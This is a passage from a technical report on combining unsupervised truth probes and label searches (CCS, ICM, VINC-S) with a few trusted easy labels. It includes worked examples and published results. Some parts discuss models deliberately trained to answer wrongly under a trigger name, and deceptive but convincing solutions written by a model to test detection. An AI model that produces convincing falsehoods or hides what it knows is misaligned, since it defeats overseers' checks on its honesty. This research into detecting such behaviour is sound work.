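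Restricting CCS to linear probes rules out few labelings of the training questions. Burns and colleagues trained on up to 600 questions per dataset, and the activations of large models have thousands of dimensions. With 600 contrast pairs in 4,000 dimensions, any labeling that uses both answers at least once can be fit by some direction, unless the activations are linearly dependent beyond what the mean subtraction causes. Increasing the probe's weights along that direction then brings the CCS loss arbitrarily close to zero. Most of these directions would fail on new questions, so the features that matter in practice are the ones the model represents strongly and across many questions.

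These features also have to involve the proposed answer. A professor's preference for "yes" is the same in both halves of a contrast pair, so its effect on the activations cancels when the probe compares them. The probe needs a feature that differs between the halves, such as "the proposed answer agrees with the professor". A model that reads a professor's opinion and then an answer would plausibly compare the two, but it is much less likely to combine an answer with the number of letters in the question. However, Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe that seems to track a character's opinion may only detect whether two words in the prompt match.

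### Are there only a few truth-like features?

The theorems do not determine how many strongly represented features satisfy the consistency conditions. Burns suggested in 2022 that there may be only a few, and that a researcher could list them and identify the one that corresponds to the model's knowledge. Easy labels would be well suited to identifying it, since choosing from a short list takes little information.

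Farquhar and colleagues argue that a language model can represent many features that satisfy consistency. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs will mostly be consistent, because people who deny a statement usually affirm its negation. Adding more laws of probability to the loss, as Hess and Levine propose, would exclude arbitrary labelings such as those based on letter counts, but a sensible person's beliefs would satisfy most of those laws too.

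Farquhar and colleagues compare the problem to learning "disentangled" representations, in which each part of a network's internal code stands for one underlying factor of the data. Researchers had already found that unlabeled data alone does not seem to identify such representations, so choosing one requires some supervision or a built-in assumption.

### How many labels it takes to choose among candidates

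Suppose the unsupervised search returns two probes, one that tracks correctness and one that tracks something else. Both assign a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 to every statement in the hard set, so each has a CCS loss of 0.01. The numbers here and below are illustrative, not experimental results.

The easy labels can separate the two probes, although the CCS loss could not. The usual measure of fit to labels is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. On the easy set, the correctness probe gives every correct label 0.9, so its cross-entropy is −ln(0.9) = 0.105. If the other probe gives the correct label 0.9 on half of the easy items and 0.1 on the rest, its cross-entropy is the average of 0.105 and −ln(0.1) = 2.303, which is 1.204.

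Few labels are enough for this. A feature unrelated to truth matches each label with probability ½, so it matches k labels in a row with probability 2⁻ᵏ. If there are N such features, the chance that at least one of them matches all the labels is at most N · 2⁻ᵏ, even if the features resemble one another. Keeping that chance below δ requires

k ≥ log₂(N/δ).

With 256 candidates and δ = 1%, this comes to 14.6, so 15 labels suffice. A million candidates would need 27. A search can easily produce a few hundred candidates, since ten random starts for each of nine prompts, with two possible signs, already give 180. Choices about the loss may add more. Fry and colleagues suggest that a few labeled examples may be enough to choose the setting in their alternative loss for each dataset. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* recasts CCS as an eigenproblem, which typically has many solutions,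 each a possible candidate.

The formula is useful only if the unsupervised step produces a short list of candidate labelings. If every labeling of 1,000 hard items were a candidate, the formula would require 1,007 labels, and the unlabeled data would not have helped.

It also assumes that the correctness probe makes no mistakes on the easy items. A probe that is right 90% of the time matches all 15 labels only 21% of the time, so a rule requiring a perfect match would usually discard it. A looser rule accepts any candidate that matches at least 75% of the labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray from its expected value, 82 labels are enough to keep the chance of accepting any of the 256 unrelated features below 1%. With that many labels, the correctness probe falls below the cutoff less than once in a thousand times.

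A feature that is partly related to the truth takes more labels to rule out. On number comparisons, a probe that detects only whether the first number is large agrees with the truth about three times in four, because a large first number is usually the larger one. This probe has a 1.3% chance of matching all 15 labels, compared with 0.003% for an unrelated feature. Ruling out 256 such candidates would take 36 labels, again assuming the correct probe makes no mistakes.

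### Which spurious features easy labels exclude

The counting argument relies on each easy item being an independent test of the spurious feature. But the easy items don't test some features at all, and other features match the correct label on every easy item. The next table gives the losses of five probes when the easy set is number comparisons and the hard set is math solutions that come with a professor's opinion.

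| What the probe reads | CCS loss on the hard set | Cross-entropy on the easy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| A feature that varies independently of truth on the easy items | 0.01 | 1.204 |
| Agreement with the professor | 0.01 | 0.693 |
| Correctness, plus a larger weight on agreement with the professor | 0.002 | 0.105 |
| Common human belief, where people are right on every easy item | 0.01 | 0.105 |

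Easy labels rule out a feature that varies independently of truth on the easy items. For example, if the easy set contains true and false statements of all lengths, the labels rule out a tendency to call longer statements true. When people who write easy items suspect a particular feature, they can make it vary independently of truth.

The number comparisons do let us choose the correctness probe over a probe that reads only agreement with the professor. No professor appears in the comparisons, so the agreement probe outputs 0.5 on them and has a cross-entropy of ln 2 = 0.693.

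But a linear probe adds features together, so it can give correctness a weight of 2.2 and agreement with the professor a weight of 5. Suppose each feature is +1 or −1 where it is present. On a number comparison only correctness is present, so the probe gives the right label a probability of σ(2.2) = 0.9, as before. On a math solution that is correct but contradicts the professor, the probe outputs σ(2.2 − 5) = 0.06, so it labels the solution incorrect, as the professor does. If the professor is right half the time, the probe's average CCS loss on the math solutions is about 0.002, lower than the correctness probe's. Both probes fit the easy labels equally well, and adding more comparisons would not change this.

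A larger weight on correctness would also have lowered both losses, so this outcome isn't inevitable. Which solution training finds probably depends on how strongly the activations represent each feature. The easy labels don't constrain features that are absent from the easy items, so they don't influence how the probe weighs the professor's opinion.

A feature that coincides with truth on the easy items causes the most trouble. Graders choose easy items because people get them right, so "what an educated person would say" matches every label, however many there are. The labels may even favor it over the truth. If the activations represent human belief more clearly than correctness, a probe might assign each correct label a probability of 0.99 by reading human belief and 0.9 by reading correctness. Each label is then 1.1 times as probable under the human-belief probe, and 100 labels together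 are about 14,000 times as probable, so adding more easy labels strengthens the evidence for the wrong feature.

Such labels still exclude the beliefs of people who get easy things wrong. Separating truth from educated opinion would require items that educated people tend to get wrong but that someone can check, such as common misconceptions or arithmetic that invites a particular slip. These items are harder to collect, and they can rule out only the opinions of people who haven't checked. The hard set may contain questions that even careful checkers get wrong, and no easy label distinguishes what the model knows from what the checkers believe on those questions. Farquhar and colleagues raise the corresponding problem for supervised methods, which require accurate labels even for systems that know things people do not.

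### Coherence as description length

The arguments so far concern particular probes. Qiu and colleagues offer a more general theory of why unlabeled data helps, and it is one of the few formal results that cover both trusted labels and coherence. They measure coherence as the logarithm (here to base 2) of a labeling's joint probability. An outcome with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to encode, so the negative of the coherence is the length of the shortest description of the labels for someone who has the model. The more coherent a labeling is, the more the model can be used to compress it. If every one of 1,000 labels has a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, the description takes 152 bits, and if each has a probability of 0.5, it takes 1,000.

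Qiu and colleagues then assume N trusted labels and any number of unlabeled items. Fitting the trusted labels alone leaves everything else open, so they choose the labeling with the highest value of

accuracy on the trusted labels − √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N],

where L is the description length in bits and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The subtracted term is a *regularizer*, a penalty on complicated solutions. It measures how far accuracy on the trusted labels might differ from accuracy on the whole set, and it shrinks as labels accumulate.

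Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the accuracy of the chosen labeling. The bound depends on the *prior*, the probability distribution that determines description lengths. It is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest prior anyone can obtain, because it learned from the largest sample of data. If so, coherence under a pretrained model is optimal in the sense that it gives the best worst-case bound of any penalty of its type.

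The theory is only suggestive for ICM, because its two-way score is not a joint probability or a description length. Qiu and colleagues say a formal analysis of ICM was difficult or intractable.

### What the theory would need to justify easy labels

These bounds are too weak to be useful with a small set of easy labels. With the 152-bit labeling and an accepted chance of failure δ of 1%, the penalty is 3.2 for 15 trusted labels. Accuracy is never above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing with fewer than 157 labels, and reducing the penalty to 0.1 takes about 15,600. The optimality theorem also requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the description length, so for the same labeling δ would have to be far below one in 10⁴⁵. Qiu and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They add that maximizing a lower bound is weaker than being the best method in practice, and that they have not compared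 coherence with other regularizers experimentally.

The sampling assumption matters more for easy labels. The bound assumes that the trusted labels are a random sample of the items the method has to label, and easy labels are not a random sample of the hard set. Qiu and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large when the unlabeled items have nothing in common with the labeled ones. In their setting, the labeled data includes whatever the model learned in pretraining, so number comparisons and math solutions may be related. The theorem doesn't determine how much they have in common inside a particular model, so that has to be measured.

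One of their results does explain how easy labels could help. Applied to this setting, it states that

log P(hard labels | easy labels) + log P(easy labels) = log P(hard labels) + log P(easy labels | hard labels).

Because the easy labels are fixed, log P(easy labels) is a constant. Finding the hard labels most coherent with the easy ones in the prompt is therefore the same as finding hard labels that are coherent among themselves and also predict the easy answers well. This equivalence assumes that the order of examples in the prompt doesn't matter, which is only approximately true of language models. Qiu and colleagues also conjecture that maximizing coherence in this way matches the penalized objective above, but only with the right number of unlabeled items. They give a heuristic argument for this but no proof.

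The identity also shows how a large hard set can outweigh the labels. Suppose that the correct hard labels lead the model to give each of 15 easy answers a probability of 0.9, while a labeling based on the professor leaves each at 0.5. The easy labels then favor the correct labeling by 12.7 bits, a factor of about 6,700. But if the hard set has 1,000 items and the professor labeling is slightly more predictable, with an average probability of 0.91 per label instead of 0.90, it gains about 16 bits, which is more than the easy labels contribute. Qiu and colleagues similarly advise using about as many unlabeled items as comparable labeled ones, because too many can overwhelm the supervised signal.

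They also respond to the objection that a coherence search might settle on a consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that the model was pretrained on a great deal of evidence against most such theories, so labelings that fit them have low coherence from the start. In a preliminary test, they had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related math problems, along with solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. A judge model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored solutions individually. But the honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how much more probable the solutions to related problems were together than separately.

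The deceptive solutions came from a prompt, and Qiu and colleagues do not know whether the same signal would expose falsehoods that arise naturally or through training. Common human belief is also a harder case than a conspiracy theory. It appears often and consistently in pretraining text, so labels that follow it could be highly coherent and also agree with every easy label.

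## Ways to build easy labels into an unsupervised method

A method can add easy labels to the loss that trains a probe, use them to set the weights of existing probes, include them among the examples in a label search, or use them to train a filter that discards doubtful labels after the search. The choice affects which wrong solutions the labels exclude and how easily the unlabeled data can outweigh the labels.

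### Adding a supervised loss to CCS

The most direct design trains one probe on both sets at once. Canavan and colleagues minimize a weighted sum,

L = L_CCS(hard set) + λ · L_CE(easy set),

where L_CCS is the CCS loss, L_CE is the cross-entropy on the easy labels, and λ sets how much the labels count. The procedure has four steps:

1. Turn every hard item and every easy item into a contrast pair and record the activations of both halves.
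2. Normalize the activations as in CCS.
3. Adjust the probe's weights to reduce L. Hard items contribute through the consistency and confidence losses, and easy items through the cross-entropy.
4. Score a new item by the difference between the probe's readings of its two halves.

Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on easy labels alone, using number comparisons. In preliminary tests, the probe performed similarly when they added more of Marks and Tegmark's true-or-false datasets.

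Neither the paper nor the two blog posts about the work gives the value of λ. The illustrative probes from the previous section show that this value matters. Any positive λ gives a probe and its reversed version different total losses. Reversing a probe that gives every correct easy label 0.9 raises its cross-entropy from 0.105 to 2.303 and leaves its CCS loss unchanged. With a very small λ, however, training that starts near the reversed solution may stay there, so it is still worth training from several starting points and keeping the run with the lowest total loss.

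The labels need more weight when a wrong feature fits the hard set better than correctness does. Suppose a probe that detects agreement with the professor outputs 0.99 and 0.01 on every hard pair. Its CCS loss is 0.0001, while the correctness probe's is 0.01. On the easy labels, the agreement probe has a cross-entropy of 0.693 and the correctness probe 0.105. The correctness probe has the lower total loss only if the label weight λ exceeds 0.0099 / 0.588, or about 0.017.

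With too large a λ, the method would produce nearly the same probe as training on the easy labels alone. At λ = 100, lowering the cross-entropy by 0.001 reduces the total loss by 0.1, ten times the correctness probe's entire CCS loss. Training would then favor any quirk of number comparisons that slightly improves the fit, regardless of its effect on the hard set.

A researcher can't tune λ by accuracy on the hard set, because its answers are unknown. Accuracy on held-out comparisons would tend to favor a large λ, since it measures only performance on comparisons. It would be better to tune λ on a labeled task of intermediate difficulty, though the best λ for that task may not be best for the hard set.

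No value of λ rules out two of the illustrative probes. The one that reads correctness but gives more weight to the professor always has a lower total than the pure correctness probe, and the one that reads common human belief has the same total. A large enough λ does exclude constant answers, reversed answers and features that vary independently of truth on the easy items. In Canavan and colleagues' stress tests, no method, including this one, did well reliably.

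### Proposing candidates and weighting them

A second design keeps the two sources apart. The hard set supplies many candidate probes without labels, and the easy labels determine how much each one counts. Canavan and colleagues use N = 128 or N = 256 candidates and proceed as follows:

1. Generate N directions. One version takes the first N principal components of the differences between the halves of the hard set's contrast pairs. Another draws N directions at random.
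2. Measure each candidate's AUROC on the easy set.
3. Convert the AUROCs into weights that add up to 1.
4. Score each hard item by the weighted sum of the candidates' scores.

The third step uses a softmax, a standard formula for turning numbers into shares:

wᵢ = exp((Aᵢ − 0.5) / T) / Σⱼ exp((Aⱼ − 0.5) / T).

Here Aᵢ is the AUROC of candidate i, and T is the temperature, which Canavan and colleagues set to 0.1. Subtracting 0.5 doesn't change the result, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. A lower temperature concentrates the weight on the best candidates.

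A temperature of 0.1 concentrates it only mildly. Suppose one candidate has an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy set and the other 127 have 0.6. The good candidate contributes exp(4) = 54.6 to the sum and each of the others contributes exp(1) = 2.72. The total is 54.6 + 127 × 2.72 = 399.8, so the good candidate gets 13.7% of the weight. Other temperatures would give quite different shares:

| Temperature | Weight of the candidate at 0.9 | Weight of each candidate at 0.6 |
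|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.78% |
| 0.1 | 13.7% | 0.68% |
| 0.05 | 76% | 0.19% |
| 0.02 | more than 99.9% | close to 0 |

At a temperature of 0.1, even a candidate with a perfect AUROC of 1 would get only 54% of the weight if the other 127 were at chance. With 256 candidates instead of 128, the weight on the candidate with an AUROC of 0.9 falls to 7.3%. In their forum post, Canavan and colleagues call this approach "selecting the truthful one with easy labels", but the softmax version is closer to an average weighted towards the better candidates.

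Whether a weight of 13.7% is enough depends on whether the other candidates' errors are independent. Assume that all candidates' scores vary equally widely. If the 127 weaker candidates err independently, their errors mostly cancel, and the good candidate dominates because the spread of their weighted sum is about 0.077, compared with 0.137 for the good candidate. If the weaker candidates all lean towards the professor's answer, their combined weight is 0.863, which outweighs the good candidate six to one.

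Scores on the first principal component vary the most by construction, so they affect the sum more than scores on a later component with the same weight. Canavan and colleagues tried rescaling every candidate so that its scores had a variance of 1 on the training set. This made performance worse on the math problems with a professor's opinion, possibly because rescaling amplifies the late components, which may carry mostly noise.

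The version with random directions hardly counts as a combined method. It draws the directions without using any data and sets their weights with the easy set, so the unlabeled hard items don't affect how the probe ranks solutions. This makes it an unusual form of easy-to-hard generalization. Only the principal-component version takes its candidate directions from the hard set.

A reversed candidate with an AUROC of 0.1 gets only about 1/3,000 of the weight of a candidate with an AUROC of 0.9. This wastes information, because flipping the reversed candidate's sign would raise its AUROC to 0.9, but the published description of the weighting doesn't include this step. A feature that varies independently of truth on the comparisons has an AUROC of about 0.5, so it gets a small but nonzero weight.

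This design can separate correctness from agreement with the professor, whereas training with the added loss can settle on a mixture of the two. Principal components are uncorrelated with one another over the hard set, so if the two properties vary independently, lie along perpendicular directions and differ in variance, they can end up in separate components. The easy labels can then favor correctness. But no weighting can recover correctness if none of the candidates captures it, or exclude a candidate that tracks common human belief.

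Canavan and colleagues also test a version called consensus weighting, which needs no easy labels. It adds the candidates one at a time, giving each a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current sum on more than half of the hard items and −1 otherwise. Which candidates count as reversed therefore depends on the hard set. If most candidates partly follow the professor, the consensus will too. Easy labels are one way to provide a standard from outside the group.

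### VINC-S: a probe with an exact solution

The probe trained on both losses depends on λ, the starting point and the details of training. EleutherAI designed a probe called VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision) that does not depend on the starting point or the details of training. It extends the principal-component probe by adding two terms, one of which uses labels.

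VINC-S needs several paraphrases of each statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris", and the same number of paraphrases of its negation. For statement i, write x̄ᵢ⁺ for the average activations over the paraphrases and x̄ᵢ⁻ for the average over the paraphrases of the negation. The probe is a direction w of length 1. Each term rewards or penalizes a property of the readings along w:

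| Term | Matrix | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | A_var = Cov(x̄⁺) + Cov(x̄⁻) | Readings differ widely from one statement to the next |
| Invariance | A_inv = −(average covariance within each group of paraphrases) | Paraphrases of one statement get similar readings |
| Negation | A_neg = −Cov(x̄⁺, x̄⁻) − Cov(x̄⁻, x̄⁺) | A statement reads high when its negation reads low |
| Supervised | A_sup = Cov(x̄_T, x̄_F) | Labeled true statements read far from labeled false ones |

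In the last row, x̄_T and x̄_F are the average activations of the labeled true and false statements, and A_sup is the covariance matrix of those two points. The supervised term along w is proportional to the square of w · (x̄_T − x̄_F), so it is largest when w points from the false average to the true one.

The method adds the four matrices, each multiplied by a weight that is zero or positive:

A = λ_var A_var + λ_inv A_inv + λ_neg A_neg + λ_sup A_sup,

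and looks for the direction w of length 1 that maximizes wᵀAw. Setting the derivative to zero under the length constraint gives

Aw = μw,

which means that w must be an eigenvector of A, a direction that A stretches or shrinks without turning. The value of the objective at an eigenvector is its eigenvalue μ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the most positive eigenvalue. Standard algorithms compute it directly. The method needs no random starts and no gradual training, and it can build up A from a stream of data without storing the activations.

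Suppose correctness and agreement with the professor lie along perpendicular, uncorrelated directions, and the three unsupervised terms together give correctness a value of 1 and agreement a value of 4. Without labels, the best direction is agreement. The labeled number comparisons don't mention a professor, so the supervised term raises only the value of correctness. If it adds 5, correctness has a value of 6 and becomes the best direction. Any mix of the two directions has a lower value, such as 5 halfway between them, so the best direction has no component along agreement.

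The added loss behaved differently in the same situation because a CCS probe can put more weight on the professor feature without putting less on correctness, whereas the fixed length of w makes the two compete. This case is idealized, though. If the two features overlap so that the off-diagonal entries of A are 1, the best direction tilts 22.5 degrees towards the professor feature.

As with the principal-component probe, the sign has to come from labels, because even the supervised term is squared and so is the same for either sign. EleutherAI chooses the sign by AUROC on labeled examples. It also uses an erasure method called LEACE to remove any linear trace of which half of a pair an activation comes from and which paraphrase template produced it. Erasing the first serves the same purpose as CCS's mean subtraction.

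VINC-S contains two familiar probes as special cases. With only the supervised term, it is the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. With only the variance and negation terms, weighted equally, it is the principal-component probe. Researchers can therefore compare methods with and without labels by changing four weights.

EleutherAI made the comparison on the Quirky Models benchmark, which consists of 12 tasks and matching language models. The models answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when the name is "Bob". EleutherAI trained each probe on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested it on harder questions with Bob, where the model's output is wrong but its activations may still encode the right answer. Averaged over all layers, the AUROCs were:

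| Probe | AUROC on hard questions with Bob |
|---|---|
| Best settings (variance term, no negation term) | 0.648 |
| Supervised term only | 0.63 |
| Variance and negation terms only | 0.611 |

All the settings with the variance term but not the negation term did about equally well, so labels made no clear difference once the variance term was present. EleutherAI calls the supervised term somewhat useful but no better than the variance term, and possibly slightly worse. The negation term, which corresponds to the consistency idea behind CCS, lowered average performance. EleutherAI considers all these effects small and the experimental side of the project largely unsuccessful.

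The benchmark also doesn't test the combination this report is about, because the probes were fitted to the easy questions and the unsupervised terms did not use the hard ones. Adding consistency terms to the easy labels did little to help the probes generalize to harder questions. A version that computed the first three matrices on the hard set and A_sup on the easy set would combine the two approaches, and the same eigenvector calculation would solve it. Another limitation, which EleutherAI points out, is that the probes read activations at the position of the answer, where the fine-tuned models had not been trained to process text.

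### Trusted labels inside a label search

ICM searches for labels rather than for a direction, so trusted examples can be included like any others. Their labels can be held fixed or used as starting values that the search may later change.

ICM normally starts from eight random labels, and replacing these with trusted ones is a small change, but ICM may later relabel them. Suppose the model, given the other labels, assigns a trusted label a probability of 0.4 and the opposite label 0.6. With α at its starting value of 50, switching the label raises that item's part of the score by 50 × ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 20 points. If the other labels remain as predictable as before, ICM always accepts the switch. Trusted starting labels therefore stay in place mainly where the model already predicts them. Even a label that is later switched can influence the labels ICM adds before reconsidering that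 item. When Wen and colleagues started from golden labels, average accuracy was about the same as with random ones.

Fixing the labels requires changes at four points in the search:

1. Start with the trusted labels in place of the eight random ones.
2. Draw only unlabeled or machine-labeled items, never trusted ones.
3. When repairing a contradiction, change only labels that are not trusted.
4. Include the trusted items when computing mutual predictability, so that the score rises when the other labels make the trusted ones more probable.

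In the example above, the search can no longer improve its score by switching the trusted label, only by finding other labels that make the trusted one more probable. Raising that label's probability from 0.4 to 0.9 adds 50 × ln(0.9 / 0.4), or about 41 points, to the score. The score therefore rewards changing the hard labels to fit the trusted one, as it should.

The fourth change is easy to overlook, but without it the score would not penalize a set of hard labels that made the trusted answers look improbable, even though the trusted labels would still appear in every prompt and influence each new label. The third change has no effect when the easy items are number comparisons and the hard ones are math solutions, because no logical rule connects the two. It matters when a trusted item belongs to the same problem as a hard one. For instance, if someone can verify that one of several proposed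 answers is right, every solution with a different answer must be false.

Bootstrapped few-shot prompting can also use trusted labels either only at the start or throughout. They can replace the zero-shot predictions used as examples in the first round, but new predictions will take their place in the next round unless the researcher keeps them in every prompt. In the scalable version of ICM, the researcher would add the trusted examples to the fine-tuning data for every fold and never change their labels. Fifteen trusted labels among 4,500 machine-made ones would probably need to be repeated or given extra weight to have a noticeable effect.

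Qiu and colleagues propose another search that can easily include fixed labels. Their algorithm uses Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks an item and replaces its label with one drawn from the model's probabilities given all the current labels. Under mild conditions, the search eventually spends most of its time on highly coherent labelings. If it never redraws the trusted labels, it approximately samples labelings of the remaining items given those labels.

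*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses ICM to infer how a particular group of people, such as the population of a country, would answer survey questions about values. The search works less well for groups that the model's pretraining data probably covers poorly. For these groups, the researchers first run ICM without labels and find the questions whose labels are least predictable from the others. They then collect human labels for four of these questions per group, hold these labels fixed, and rerun the search. The resulting labels generalize better than those from a search with the same number of human labels on arbitrary questions.

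Mahbub and colleagues rerun the search instead of simply adding the four labels to the prompt because isolated answers may not steer the model reliably if they conflict with the rest of its picture of the group. Their other experiments support the idea that labels have to fit together. When they altered ICM's labels to make them less coherent but equally accurate, few-shot prompts built from those labels worked worse on all four of their datasets.

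The four labels in this study were not easy labels in the sense used here, because they were for the questions the model was least sure of. Those questions were not hard for people, since members of a group are the authority on their own opinions. No study appears to have kept easy labels fixed throughout a search over a task that people can't judge. Still, the result suggests how to choose among the items that people can check. Easy labels can change the rest of the labeling when the model doubts them, but have little effect when it already predicts them with near certainty. Common misconceptions would be good candidates, and could also help separate truth from human belief.

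Fixed labels rule out the reversed labeling much more firmly than a starting label does. If the prompt leads the model to associate "True" with correct comparisons, hard labels that reverse this will make the trusted answers improbable. Fixed labels also count against labeling every solution "False", but they do much less to rule out labels that follow the professor. A search could fit both the trusted labels and the professor by using one rule for comparisons and another for math problems, and a language model can easily predict labels that follow different rules for different kinds of question.

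### Filtering machine-made labels

Researchers can also use the easy labels after an unsupervised method has produced a large set of labels of uneven quality. They train a small classifier on the easy labels to predict which of the machine-made labels are correct, then keep only those that score highly.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, do this for weak-to-strong generalization, where a large "student" model learns from the answers of a small "teacher". The procedure needs a *source* dataset with known answers and a *target* dataset without them:

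1. Have the teacher answer the source questions, and mark each answer correct or incorrect.
2. Train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict these marks from the teacher's activations at the last token of its answer.
3. Have the teacher answer the target questions, and use the trust function to score each answer between 0 and 1.
4. Train the student on the answers with the highest scores.

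The source labels come from a different dataset, which in one experiment was also easier. In that experiment, the researchers trained a trust function on MATH, a standard collection of math problems, and applied it to the teacher's answers to the harder problems of OMNI-MATH. 69% of the answers it kept were correct. A student with 4 billion parameters solved 10.9% of the test problems before this training, 19.6% after training on a random selection of the teacher's answers, 22.0% after training on the filtered answers, and 22.9% after training on correct ones. Filtering closed most of the gap between random and correct answers, but the unfiltered answers had already produced most of the improvement.

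The trust functions worked when the source and target had the same format and did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that trust is partly tied to the type of task, so a filter trained on number comparisons may not work on written solutions. Their source datasets were also full benchmarks, not a handful of easy questions.

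The same procedure could filter labels from ICM or CCS, with the easy items as the source. It would work best when the errors are scattered. If the labels follow the professor throughout, dropping the wrong ones leaves only problems on which the professor was right, so training on the remaining labels can't teach a model to distinguish being correct from agreeing with the professor. With true-or-false labels, flipping a label that has a very low trust score, instead of dropping it, keeps the solutions that could show the difference in the training set.

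## Experiments with probes on standard datasets

A combined method is worth using only if it outperforms each of its sources used alone. For probes, Burns and colleagues tested CCS on unlabeled data, Hase and colleagues tested training on easy labels, and a third group ran both kinds of probe on the same models. None of them trained a probe on both sources at once, so their results are baselines for a combined method.

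### Unlabeled data alone

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models released between 2019 and 2021, using ten datasets. The tasks include judging whether a review is positive, whether one sentence implies another, which ending fits a story and which of two solutions to a household problem would work. The researchers turned each task into a choice between two answers, balanced the labels and drew 1,000 items from each dataset (500 from the smallest). They trained CCS on 60% of the items without using the labels and tested it on the rest. The results are averages over about nine prompt wordings per dataset.

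The baseline is zero-shot prompting. Models often lean towards one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers moved the cutoff until each answer made up half of the predictions. This calibration raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. As an upper reference point, they trained a supervised linear probe on golden labels from the same datasets.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
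|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (2019) | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| T5 (2019) | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| DeBERTa (2020) | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| UnifiedQA (2020) | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-J (2021) | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average excludes the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat calibrated prompting by 4 points, about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and the supervised probe. Much of that margin comes from T5. On the other four models the margin averages under 2 points, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse. However, CCS was less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation in accuracy across prompts of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

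CCS had a clearer advantage with misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each item. Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its encoder rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop.

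Burns and colleagues also found that a CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews, one of the simplest tasks, averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on the dataset they were tested on. They suspect that correct and incorrect answers differ especially clearly on easy tasks. The result is awkward for combined methods because, if they are right, unlabeled examples of the harder tasks added little that an easy task could not supply.

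### What random probes leave for CCS to explain

The baseline for CCS should be higher than the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way choice. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) scored CCS probes at their random initial weights, before any training. These probes averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%.

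Random probes can do this partly because the evaluation reports the better of the two signs, which takes one bit of information from the test labels. This effect is small, since coin flips on 400 test items would average only about 52% after the better sign was chosen. More likely, much of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs, as Fry and colleagues concluded about CCS, so even an arbitrary direction partly separates true statements from false ones.

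CCS still did better than random probes. Collin Burns, the lead researcher on CCS, replied to Roger that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors fivefold, and doubted that random directions would do as well on most models and datasets. Only the gain over random probes can be credited to CCS, and the original experiments did not measure it.

Roger also tested whether CCS finds the only good direction. After training a probe, he trained another at right angles to it, then a third at right angles to both, and continued for 20 rounds. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered the accuracy of a probe trained on all datasets from 92% to 91%. But removing the difference between the average activations of true and false statements lowered both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. The 20 probes therefore seem to use the same information, each mixed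 with something else, and the difference between the labeled averages locates it more directly than CCS does. This supports using labels, provided that the difference points the same way on easy and hard items.

Roger concluded that choosing among these probes takes at least 20 bits, since adding together any subset of the 20 directions makes another candidate, which gives about a million. By the earlier formula for unrelated features, 27 trusted labels would be enough, but these candidates are nearly all accurate, so easy labels would barely separate them. Burns replied that directions are equivalent for his purposes if they sort the statements into the same two groups. This is reasonable as long as they also agree on the items nobody can check.

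### Where CCS is unstable

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* ran CCS from 30 random starts on nine datasets, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (July 2023). When the probe read the answer token, its accuracy was 99% to 100% from every start on number comparisons, translations and the locations of cities. Accuracy averaged 71% on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another, with a standard deviation of 14 points. It averaged 59% on COPA, which tests everyday causes and effects, and 54% on RTE, another implication task.

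Consistency methods can go wrong on COPA even though no one added a misleading feature to the data. One item begins "The host served dinner to his guests" and offers two sequels, that the guests were gracious and that they went hungry. The most contrast-consistent direction separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. The second most consistent direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. The model therefore represented some information about the correct answer, but pleasantness was more salient.

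The same paper reports the accuracy of each of the first five principal components of the pair differences, the kind of candidates that Canavan and colleagues weight with easy labels. The best component was often not the first:

| Dataset and token | CCS, average | First component | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA, answer | 59% | 54% | 71% (second) |
| RTE, answer | 54% | 49% | 68% (second) |
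| Cities, final period | 99% | 51% | 97% (second) |
| Amazon reviews, final period | 93% | 53% | 92% (second) |
| Number comparisons, final period | 91% | 56% | 94% (fourth) |

Using labels to choose the right component would greatly improve the principal-component probe in all five rows. In the last three, though, CCS already does about as well without labels. CCS trails the best component by more than ten points only on COPA and RTE. Even those gaps are optimistic estimates of what easy labels could add, because the best component was chosen using the task's own labels.

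### Easy labels alone

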